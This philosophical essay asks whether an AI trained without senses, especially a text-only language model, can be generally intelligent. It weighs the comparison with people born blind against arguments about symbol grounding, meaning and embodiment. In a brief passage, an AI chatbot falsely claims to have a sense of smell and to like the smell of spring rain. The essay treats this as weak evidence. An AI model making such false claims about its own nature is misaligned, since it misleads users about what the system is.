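# Blindness, colour and whether an AI system without human senses can be generally intelligent

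## The comparison between a blind person and an AI system without senses

General intelligence is broad and flexible cognitive ability across many kinds of task, though researchers define it in rival ways. People have it, and several companies are trying to build machines that have it too. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn largely from text, and many earlier ones learned only from text. A system trained only on text has never seen or felt a ripe tomato. Some scientists and philosophers hold that such a system cannot really think, whatever it writes. Others reply that people born blind have never seen a tomato's colour either, and nobody doubts their intelligence for that reason.

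In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) sets out the argument that language models lack genuine thought because it requires sensory capacities, which they lack. The premise that thought requires sensory capacities has a long history. Chalmers quotes Aristotle's claim that the soul never thinks without an image, and names Plato and Descartes as opponents of this view. The comparison with blindness challenges the premise with a familiar human case.

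### The parity argument

A physicist who has been blind from birth can explain that visible light runs from wavelengths of about 400 nanometres at the violet end to about 700 at the red end, and that a prism spreads sunlight into a band because glass bends the shorter wavelengths more. She can explain that the sky is blue because air scatters light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength, and calculate that blue light at 450 nanometres scatters about four times as strongly as red light at 650. She also knows that orange lies between red and yellow. Like her, a language model that has learned only from text can give these explanations and do the same calculation without ever having seen blue.

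The parity argument asks for equal treatment of the two:

1. A person blind from birth has never seen colour.
2. That lack does not count against the person's general intelligence.
3. A text-only model has never seen colour either.
4. If a missing sense does not count against a person's general intelligence, it should not count against a machine's, unless some relevant difference separates the two.
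5. So, unless there is such a difference, the fact that the model has never seen colour does not count against its general intelligence.

The argument removes one reason for denying that the model is intelligent, but it is not evidence that the model is intelligent. A pocket calculator has never seen colour either, and the argument gives no reason to think that a calculator is intelligent.

Most of the disagreement is about the exception in the fourth premise. The physicist hears and touches things, has a body, and grew up among people who talked to her about the objects they were handling together. A text-only model has none of this. There is also a logical gap. Blind people show that intelligence is possible without sight, and deaf people that it is possible without hearing, but it does not follow that it is possible without both, let alone without every sense. Similarly, being able to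 live without either kidney does not mean that a person can live without both. The human evidence does not extend to the absence of every sense. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked all senses from birth, including bodily senses, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never come to think, given human biology and present medicine.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, makes an argument similar to the parity argument, though it is more about understanding than general intelligence. He quotes the deafblind American writer Helen Keller on her private scheme of colours, in which pink recalled a baby's cheek and one of two reds was the red of warm blood. He argues that Keller built this scheme from language and other people's experience, and that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, has a web of associations with a similar source. The linguist Emily Bender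 (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, objects to the comparison. In her view, it likens blind and deafblind people, because of their disability, to something plainly not human. The numbered argument does not need that likeness, since it starts from the premise that blind people are fully intelligent and concerns only whether one lack disqualifies a machine. Her objection has more force against anyone who treats the rest of a blind person's life as unimportant.

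### Kinds of blindness, and why colour is the test case

People with congenital blindness have been blind from birth, with at most a minimal perception of light, so they have no memory of colour. Only this kind of blindness fits the first premise. Someone who lost their sight at ten or at forty may well remember red and be able to picture it, so their ease with colour words is little evidence of what language alone can teach.

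Colour blindness is usually a difficulty in telling certain colours apart, most often reds from greens. *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, by Leigh Hopper, describes a study of colour metaphors. The study's abstract cites recent findings that colour-blind people understand colour and reason about it abstractly very well. These findings support the parity argument less than they seem to, because colour-blind people have usually seen plenty of colour.

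Deafblindness is the full or partial loss of both sight and hearing. Keller is the usual example. Chalmers points out that she kept touch, smell, taste and her bodily senses, and that she was born able to see and hear. Writers sometimes mention her as if she had almost no senses.

Colour comes up often in this debate because it is hard to learn about without sight. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) contrasts it with words such as "glimmer". Things that glimmer tend to be smooth, and a twinkle differs from a blaze partly in intensity, which people can also hear. A blind person can therefore understand much of the meaning of "glimmer" through other senses, but people can experience colour directly only through sight. Keller's association of red with warmth is not a counterexample, because she couldn't have learned that blood is red from its warmth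 and needed someone to tell her.

### How a language model learns

Chalmers (2023) explains in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text and uses them to generate new text. Developers train it to predict the next word in a stretch of writing (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). The model gives every candidate a probability, and a training program then calculates a penalty. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. Suppose the text runs "ripe strawberries are" and the next word is "red". If the model gave "red" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; if it gave 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, to lower the penalty, and repeats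 this across far more text than any person could read. Developers usually then train the model further, for example on sample conversations that people have rated. For a text-only model, this material is also text.

A model has to learn a good deal about colour, tomatoes and falling objects to predict writing well, because writing is full of them, even though nothing in the procedure is specifically about them. Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", then asked what broke, and LaMDA replied that the bottle had. When he said he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin had broken. These two exchanges prove little, and Agüera y Arcas himself remarks that the web is full of such mishaps, but they show the sort of physical knowledge that text can contain.

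The model may be doing more than "only predicting words". Chalmers distinguishes the goal of training from the processes that training produces. Natural selection selects only for reproductive success, yet it has produced eyes and wings. Similarly, the best way to predict what people write about the New York subway may be to use an internal model of the subway. Experiments are needed to find out which language models contain such internal models.

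A text-only model is trained without images, sound or bodily input, while a multimodal model is trained on images, sound or video as well as text.

### Three claims that the comparison supports

Writers use the comparison to support claims of quite different strength:

- (a) Language alone can teach a great deal about colour.
- (b) Words can be meaningful to something that lacks the matching sense.
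- (c) General intelligence does not require every human sense.

These claims all seem obvious in the physicist's case because they are all true of her. For a machine, each claim needs its own argument, which depends on what a few terms mean.

Grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal symbol to the thing in the world it is about. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how a computer's symbols could acquire such a connection. (Chalmers warns that philosophers also use "grounding" for the way less fundamental facts consist in more fundamental ones.) Understanding is a grasp of what words mean that is good enough to reason with and to apply to new cases. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) surveys the heated dispute over whether language models have understanding "in any humanlike sense". Phenomenal knowledge is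 knowledge of what an experience is like, such as what it is like to see red. The physicist lacks phenomenal knowledge of colour, as does Mary, the imaginary scientist in a famous thought experiment who learns all about colour inside a black-and-white room.

People explained the word "red" to the physicist using other words, and she had met many of the things those words stand for. She has felt the warmth of blood, and she has felt a string vibrate under her finger, which gives her a start on waves and wavelengths. She has never seen red, but she has direct experience of what thousands of other words stand for, whereas a text-only model has none for any word. Bender concludes that such a model learns the forms of words and never their meanings. If so, text could still hold enough about colour for the model to answer almost any question correctly. In that thin sense (a) would be true of it,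 but no word would mean anything to it and (b) would be false. Agüera y Arcas replies that nobody has explained how to tell real understanding from fake, and that we should drop the idea of fake understanding until somebody does. The physicist's case does not settle this disagreement, since both can agree that her words have meaning.

The claim about general intelligence can also fail for a machine because a blind person lacks one sense, while the machine lacks all of them. It is much harder to defend the claim that general intelligence requires no human senses than the claim that it doesn't require every one. A system could also get every fact about colour right and still be unable to plan an afternoon or learn a new game. The senses might matter for how ability grows, too. Agüera y Arcas grants that people learn far more efficiently than language models do, and that having a body may be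 part of the reason.

A machine might also have general intelligence without understanding what its words mean. Chalmers takes intelligence to be, roughly, the capacity for sophisticated goal-directed behaviour, and a machine might have that capacity even if Bender is right that its words mean nothing to it.

### Models that take in images and sound

Leading models in 2026 take in images, and some take in sound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as inputs and marks audio and video as unsupported. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input for every current Claude model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) adds audio and video, and according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, the conversational model that Google released on 2 December 2026 also accepts all four kinds of input. None of these sources lists touch, smell, taste or bodily feeling. So the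 literal comparison with a blind person now applies to text-only models, and for the newest systems the comparison has to be about the senses they still lack.

Adding image input to models doesn't settle the question of principle. Anyone who says that a text-only model cannot mean anything by "red", but that a model with image input can, needs to explain what the images contributed, since both images and sentences are arrays of numbers to the model. The parity argument also applies to each sense the model still lacks: a person born without smell is no less intelligent for it, and a supporter of parity will ask why a machine should be. Text-only models are also still useful for research. Stanford University (2025) describes an experiment that put questions such as "What color is the number three?" to people and to GPT-3.5, a model that had learned from text alone, to find out how much of the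 human sense of colour comes from language and how much from seeing.

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, considers whether multimodal training makes the debate irrelevant. He grants that it removes one simple distinction between people and machines. But he doubts that grounding is all or nothing, and expects different amounts and kinds of grounding to allow different amounts and kinds of comprehension. He also thinks much human knowledge comes from acting in the world, which a collection of pictures doesn't provide.

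### A missing sense, missing experience and missing information

"The model cannot see" may mean several things that go together in ordinary human sight. Chalmers distinguishes three parts of sensing: input from the outside world, a rich kind of experience, and a picture-like form of mental representation. Each can be absent while the others remain. For instance, visual imagery needs no input, and unconscious perception involves no experience. A text-only model has a sense if any input system counts as one, but if a sense requires experience, even a model with an excellent camera may have none.

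Processing a kind of information is therefore different from having the experience that usually comes with it. The device in a paint shop that measures a chip of old paint and names the matching shade handles colour information well, but hardly anyone thinks it sees. The blind physicist cannot tell a red shirt from a green one without such a device, but she is conscious, and her inner life is as full as anyone's except for vision. A text-only model cannot process light from the shirt, and it may have no experience of any kind. A multimodal model can name the shirt's colour from a photograph, but it too may have no experience. Chalmers put the chance that the language models of 2023 were conscious somewhere under 10 percent, while warning against taking the figure too seriously. He also insists that consciousness and intelligence are different.

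These differences determine how far the example of the blind physicist supports the case for general intelligence in an AI system without human senses. Her example is a good answer to the claim that no mind can be generally intelligent without sight. It doesn't answer the objection that the model has no experience at all, because she has plenty of experience. If the objection is that the model cannot tell which shirt is red, she can't either, and a colour sensor or a person who tells them the colour would solve the problem for both.

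## The case that a missing sense does not count against general intelligence

### Teaching a machine without eyes or legs

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing, touching or hearing either, and tries to tell which is which. Turing used typed messages to draw a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no point in penalising a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

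Near the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing discussed how to make a machine that could play the imitation game. He estimated that writing the program directly might take about sixty people fifty years, even if none of their work was wasted. He therefore proposed writing a simpler program, more like a child's mind, and educating it. This pupil would have no legs and might have no eyes. Turing didn't think this need worry us much, because "the example of Miss Helen Keller shows that education can take place" as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

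Helen Keller learned without sight or hearing, and Turing infers that education requires neither. He thinks it does require two-way communication. He doesn't say that a pupil could learn with no senses at all, and Keller's case could not show that, since her teacher reached her through touch. He also doesn't say whether a machine taught without sight would know what red looks like.

Turing also argued that the channel between teacher and pupil must carry enough information. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give the machine facts and orders.

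Turing was less sure that a machine could do without sight than the Keller passage suggests. He guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher types of thinking. He thought a billion binary digits should be enough to play the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a sighted opponent has visual memories that the machine would have to match. At the end of the paper, he suggested two ways to begin: start with something abstract, like chess, or give the machine the best sense organs that money can buy, then point at things and name them, as with a child. He didn't know which was right and wanted researchers to try both.

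### Whether a concept needs a particular sense

Agüera y Arcas argues, under the heading "Modality chauvinism", that brains can learn to use whatever inputs they get, and that this should make us doubt whether any particular sense is essential to making a concept "real". One of his examples is Daniel Kish, a blind man who navigates by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Kish describes flashes of "three-dimensional fuzzy geometry", with a strong sense of position, density and texture, and says that people who navigate this way use the visual parts of their brains. Agüera y Arcas concludes that vision requires neither eyes nor light.

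The cases of Kish and Keller support different conclusions, though. An echo carries information from a wall to Kish's ear, so hearing can substitute for sight. But the echo carries no information about the wall's colour, and Kish says only that density and texture are "sort of like the color". Keller had to rely on other people's words for colour, so the argument for a text-only model has to rest on her case. Agüera y Arcas thinks her account should give pause to anyone certain that LaMDA could not understand redness. When he asked LaMDA about red, it answered that red and white paint make pink, and that embarrassment or heat can redden a face.

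But Keller had touch and smell to support her colour concepts, and a text-only model has neither. Agüera y Arcas imagines an extremely well-read person in the model's position, who is deaf and blind, has no sense of touch, taste or smell, feels cut off from their own body and remembers nothing of their own life. He uses this example to explain how LaMDA can chat about its favourite island, and admits that it is a stretch. The example won't persuade a doubter, who wants to know how such a person could have learned to read.

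He later gave an argument that doesn't depend on how many senses are missing. In Antikythera's *Transformers*, a chapter of his 2025 book, he argues that things have meaning only in relation to each other. He describes Word2Vec, a program from 2013 that represents each word by a list of numbers. Training adjusts the lists until the sum of those for the surrounding words is close to the list for a hidden word. If you then take the list for "queen", subtract the one for "king" and add the one for "man", the closest match is "woman", even though nobody gave the program a definition of "king". He thinks the smell and mushiness of a banana are further associations of the same general kind, linking patterns from the nose and mouth to patterns from words. He thinks that asking what connects all these associations to reality makes no more sense than asking what the Earth rests on.

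If he is right, a missing sense removes some strands of the web and leaves the rest, which fits what we find in blind people. But the arithmetic with "king" and "queen" shows only that a program can recover relations between words from text, not that meaning consists entirely of those relations. A person who smells a banana is responding to the banana itself, whereas the link between "banana" and "yellow" in text comes from other people who had seen bananas. Someone who thinks this difference matters to meaning can accept everything he reports about Word2Vec without accepting his view of meaning.

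### General intelligence without a body

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks applied this sort of reasoning to general intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They answer yes. They begin with a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then explain general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They use clear cases to show what is sufficient, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They think that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

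Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports the view that general intelligence need not be perfect or cover every task, since no individual person is perfect or can do everything. On this view, it also need not work as the human brain does or exceed human ability. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and we can't, but we don't think less of human intelligence for that. Nor do we think less of it because bees can see ultraviolet light and we can't.

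The paper groups its evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second covers gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. The paper concludes that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too" (an LLM is a large language model).

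*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, lists the objections that the comment answers. Two closely related ones are that language models understand only words and that they have no internal model of the physical world. The authors reply to the second that having such a model only requires being able to tell what would follow if things were different. This doesn't require sight. A person blind from birth can say what would happen to a full glass of water if somebody tilted it, and so can a text-only model. Ali Hasan, commenting on the post, objects that the reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room and doesn't address it. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and Searle concludes that correct answers do not amount to understanding. The authors could accept this and still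 say that the model has the ability they are asking about, but they would then be defending general intelligence without understanding.

A more practical version of the "only words" objection appears in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on Leiter Reports, the blog of the legal philosopher Brian Leiter. Leiter points out that judges sometimes decide cases for reasons they never write down, such as their views on social policy. A model that learns from written opinions can't find those reasons there, and he says that models therefore decide cases more like law students than like judges. A commenter replied that this sounded like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Leiter answered that it makes the models less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. The example of blind people supports the commenter, because we treat not knowing what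 red looks like as a gap in knowledge. But gaps can add up, and a system that knew nothing of people's unspoken motives would be bad at predicting what people do, which is a large part of practical reasoning.

Chen and colleagues reject the objection that models lack bodies. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, they call it an anthropocentric bias that people seem to apply only to AI. They say people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to us by radio, and would do the same for a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it. Chen and colleagues conclude that "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence."

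### What Hawking, the alien and the brain in a vat show

Hawking had motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles but largely spares the senses, and he could see and hear for decades after his diagnosis. Doctors diagnosed the disease when he was 21, by which time he had learned to walk, talk and do physics in the usual way. He therefore acquired his intelligence before he lost movement, with senses that a text-only model has never had. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, adds that Hawking remained an embodied human being who set his own goals, and thinks it illegitimate to compare him with a brain in a vat.

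Hawking's example does support the paper's conclusion, which is about movement. It also shows that a mind can be far richer than its means of expression, which matters when a system's only output is text. But it doesn't directly address the argument about blindness, which is about missing sensory input rather than limited output.

So the rest of the argument depends on the alien and the brain in the vat, and neither is as free of senses as it seems. In the usual version of the story, the brain receives electrical signals like those that eyes and skin would send it. If it receives no signals, we naturally imagine that it came from an adult with a lifetime of memories. Anyone who picked up the alien's messages would probably assume that it had evolved somewhere and had at some point perceived things.

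The examples better support a point about the concept of intelligence. Suppose the alien told us that it had never had a body or any senses apart from its radio. We might not believe it, but the claim wouldn't be a contradiction, as a bachelor's claim to have a wife would be. If that's right, having a body isn't part of what "intelligent" means. Whether something without a body can actually become intelligent is then a question of fact, and the authors offer the performance of language models as evidence that it can.

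Conner also objects that the charge of anthropocentrism is unfair, because serious defenders of embodiment don't ask for a human body, and many of them happily call some molluscs intelligent. One of their reasons for requiring embodiment is that general intelligence requires getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. He also points out that the paper's examples are of "intelligence", while its conclusion is about *general* intelligence, and something might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

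The best answer to the point about feedback is that feedback doesn't have to come through a body. The paper's example is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs software. It can run a program, read the error message and try again, so it adapts to its environment, even though that environment is text. Giving this answer means conceding that intelligence needs some channel from the outside world, but the channel need not be a human sense, which is close to what Turing took from Keller.

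### Measuring a machine by human tasks

Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the authors use the word "intelligence" in a shifty way. They first define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do. When critics mention that some of those tasks involve moving about in the physical world, the authors call this an anthropocentric bias, even though their own definition was anthropocentric. Story says a disembodied alien might be intelligent but would lack general intelligence as they define it, because it would lack motor control, one of the core human cognitive abilities.

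The authors can answer this objection. In a sentence that a commenter quotes at Leiter Reports, they say that they are not stipulating a definition but using cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", to work out what the concept covers. On this approach, human beings are the clearest examples of general intelligence, and the differences between them show which abilities are optional. Blind people can't do purely visual tasks, and people with complete paralysis can't do tasks that need movement. Both groups are generally intelligent, so the human cases alone show that neither set of tasks is essential.

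But this removes one set of tasks at a time. In a hypothetical list of a hundred cognitive tasks, ten might need sight, ten hearing, ten touch and ten movement. A blind person might do ninety of them, but a text-only model that was flawless at everything else would do sixty, which is not "almost all". Scored definitions of general intelligence need real numbers, but any list that includes perception will raise the same difficulty.

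The authors could remove all forty tasks from the list on the ground that they aren't really cognitive. They would need a reason for this, and Turing's distinction between the physical and the intellectual provides only part of one. Having soft skin is plainly physical, but recognising a friend's face in a crowd and steering a bicycle through traffic are harder to classify.

Perhaps no list of abilities will settle the question. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on another philosophy blog, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects that a definition based on "cognitive" tasks is circular if these are just tasks that require intelligence. He would define intelligence by the capacities to form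 abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. None of these capacities is a sense. Feser firmly denies that machines are intelligent, but not because they can't see.

### Why the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in a machine

Chen and colleagues argue that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines in the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment that appears at both Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, replies that we also know that other people are human. He says we credit them with intelligence because we think they produce their behaviour in much the way we do, and that their having a normal human brain is a good reason to think so. He compares this with judging whether something in a grocery shop was grown. A quick look is usually enough,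 but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit.

When Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA, for example, whether it had a sense of smell, it replied that it did and that it particularly liked the smell of spring rain. This answer is no evidence that LaMDA can smell anything, although we would believe a person who gave it, because LaMDA has no nose and learned to talk from the writings of people who can smell.

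Maudlin mentions that AI systems are not organic, did not grow up and never went to school. Their lack of senses could be added to this list, and would then be evidence against a machine's intelligence even if intelligence does not require senses. Similarly, never having been to medical school counts against a person's claim to know medicine, although someone could in principle learn it all from books. A blind person's missing sense makes no difference to our judgement because we have so much other evidence of their intelligence. The parity argument is therefore more convincing about what intelligence requires than about how readily we should believe that a machine has it.

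Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much weaker the evidence is. The odds that a system is intelligent, once we have seen its behaviour, are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

P(behaviour, if the system is intelligent) ÷ P(behaviour, if it is not)

Training a system to write as people do makes human-sounding text more likely even if the system isn't intelligent, so the ratio falls. But it can stay above 1 for some of what the system does. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 1 to 100 that a model is generally intelligent. The model then solves a wide range of problems unlike any it has encountered, and they think this success is 10,000 times as likely from an intelligent system as from an unintelligent one. The odds become 100 to 1 in favour. A critic will dispute the figure of 10,000, but that dispute is about how far imitation could explain success at particular tasks.

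Maudlin would not accept this. When another commenter asked whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him, he said no, citing an old counterexample. An enormous look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. A table with an entry for every string of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need 10,000²⁰ entries, or 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin agrees that such a table is impracticable but says it still shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. He's right about that, but he goes on to say that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

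A model that cannot store every answer has to work many of them out, and it is fair to ask how. Another commenter at Leiter Reports points to research that traces the procedures inside language models. We need this kind of evidence to apply Maudlin's view, because he thinks what matters is whether a system does something appropriately similar to what we do.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, that we don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour and have no alternative explanation that leaves out intelligence. He says we do know how language models work, because people built them to predict tokens, and that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do. He allows that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but to establish it he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its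 behaviour.

No computer could ever meet that standard, since its operations always account for its output. A person might not meet it either. If neuroscientists one day traced everything the blind physicist says to the firing of her nerve cells, she would be just as intelligent as before. We also probably don't know the mechanism in the sense Vannacci needs, since predicting tokens is only the goal of training. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" and that there is no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. The part of the objection that survives is Maudlin's point that we have to allow for training on human writing as a possible explanation of human-sounding output.

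Feser denies that this is a matter of evidence. He argues that we know a stage magician's tricks aren't real magic, however good they are, because sleight of hand could never produce it. He thinks we know in the same way that computers aren't really intelligent, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. But nerve cells respond to chemicals and voltages, which aren't meanings either. Until someone explains how brains get from these to meaning, it is hard to be sure that computers can't get there too. Feser's objection would also apply just as much to a robot with excellent sight and touch, so it doesn't depend on a missing sense.

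Another reply questions the behaviour offered as evidence that AI is already generally intelligent. Gary Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* introduces a response that he and two colleagues published in *Nature*. They argue that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The abstract of a longer version, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, acknowledges that models have in some cases correctly solved open problems in mathematics. This objection, too, has little to do with any particular sense. A blind person who changes trains at an unfamiliar station because of a cancellation shows this kind of flexibility, and a model with a camera might still lack it.

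## The case that a blind person is connected to the world and a text-only model is not

The main objection to the parity argument is that a blind person lacks one sense while a text-only model lacks them all. The blind traveller who changes trains after a cancellation hears the announcement, feels the edge of the platform with her cane and can ask a stranger which stairs to take. A text-only model has access to platforms and strangers only through writing. Most people who raise the objection focus on language, arguing that her words connect to things while the model's connect only to other words.

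### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters, so the learner goes from one to the next without finding out what anything means. Harnad thinks the task is difficult for an adult who already speaks another language. Codebreakers manage something like it with ancient scripts, because they know a language and what people tend to write about. He thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language, and he compares this learner to a program that handles symbols purely by their shapes. In a note, written decades before anyone trained a model on most of the text on the internet, he adds that access to the whole of Chinese literature would make no difference.

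His solution starts with the senses. When you look at horses, your eyes and brain form copies of the patterns that horses cast on the retina, which let you judge how alike two horses look. You then learn which features separate horses from mules and giraffes, perhaps with something like a neural network, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once you have learned both "horse" and "stripes" this way, somebody can tell you that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and you could recognise a zebra the first time you saw one, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from the words you already know.

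The physicist from the first section could learn "horse" and many other words by touch. "Red" is harder for the theory. No description of touch or sound will let her pick out a red shirt. Harnad's 1990 test was whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, and with red things she can only do the last. So either her word "red" isn't properly grounded, or a description can ground a word well enough if the words in the description have their own connection to the world. The second answer seems much more plausible, but it leaves the objection to the model unanswered, since none of the model's words has a connection of that kind.

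Harnad was writing about programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. He thought neural networks by themselves escaped the problem, and language models are neural networks. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that a similar problem arises for models trained only on text. Such a model represents words as lists of numbers, called vectors, which depend only on which words appear near which others.

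In another note, Harnad says symbol grounding is strictly a problem for explaining human thought, not for AI in general. If symbol manipulation alone produced all the intelligent performance that engineers wanted, they would have no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suspected that symbol manipulation alone would fall short, and that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. If general intelligence is defined by performance, then, the objection is a prediction that ungrounded systems will fail at some tasks.

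### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means getting from e to i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A system that learns only by predicting text is given the expressions but not the intents, and Bender and Koller argue that it can't work out from the expressions alone which intents go with them.

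They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends the sort of praise that B used to send, and A may well be satisfied, because she reads the meaning into it. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail to pass as B at this point.

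When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" They argued that more text wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument predicted behaviour poorly. Within a few years, models that had learned only from text were giving sensible advice about bears and sticks. An octopus that had read everything people have written about bears, spears, knots and the strength of wood could work out a new answer instead of memorising one.

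Good advice doesn't refute the separate claim about meaning. Bender and Koller point out that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from several objects. The physicist couldn't pick out a red counter from a pile of coloured ones either. If failing this test meant not knowing what a word means, she wouldn't know what "red" means. They could fairly reply that she passes the test for thousands of other words, but then their argument depends on the octopus failing it for all its words.

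Bender and Koller also concede a point that helps the other side. They imagine a model that has learned from all the Java code on GitHub, the code-sharing site, without ever seeing a program run. They say it would be ridiculous to ask this model to run a program, because the code doesn't contain what the model would need. But they grant that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input, and that a learner equipped to interpret these would have partial grounding. Some ordinary writing is similar, such as a laboratory report that gives both the procedure and the readings. The difference is that a program's output can itself be text, unlike a physical object such as a coconut.

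### Goals, and knowledge that nobody writes down

The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2023), accept that language models are fairly good at capturing which words people find similar. They object that people do much more with words, such as describing what is in front of them and getting what they want. They argue that a model's words are tied too closely to patterns in text and too loosely to desires, goals and beliefs. Chalmers quotes their conclusion that word meaning "must be grounded in perception and action".

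The physicist easily meets the condition about goals, even for colour. If she asks a colleague for the red mug, she wants that particular mug, and using the word "red" gets it for her even though she can't see which one it is. A camera wouldn't give a model goals, because it would only let the model perceive things. Whether training can give a model its own goals is a separate question that has little to do with the senses.

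The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2022) argue that language carries only a small part of what people know, so a system that learns only from language will have a shallow grasp of the world. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, they say that language models have no stable body or lasting world and their common sense is "skin deep".

LeCun, Lake and Browning took this side in a March 2023 public debate, which the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced as *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Chalmers took the other side, with the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan. In his slides for the debate (2023), Chalmers reported that models with image training sometimes, but not always, did slightly better than text-only models on tasks both could attempt. If lacking senses severely limited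 a model, you would expect a bigger gap. LeCun doesn't seem to have changed his mind. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company whose systems are meant to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

### What Helen Keller had before the water pump

Turing used Keller as evidence that education is possible without sight or hearing. William Rapaport (2007) describes her early years in much more detail in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, and the details support both sides of the argument.

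Keller was born in June 1880, and at six months she was saying a few words, including "wah-wah" for water. An illness took her sight and hearing when she was nineteen months old, but she kept making that one sound for years. By the age of five she could fold and sort the clean laundry. She also made up her own signs. A pull meant "come", a push meant "go", and when she wanted to hunt for eggs she put her doubled hands on the ground to mean something round in the grass. So she already knew about objects and could ask for things.

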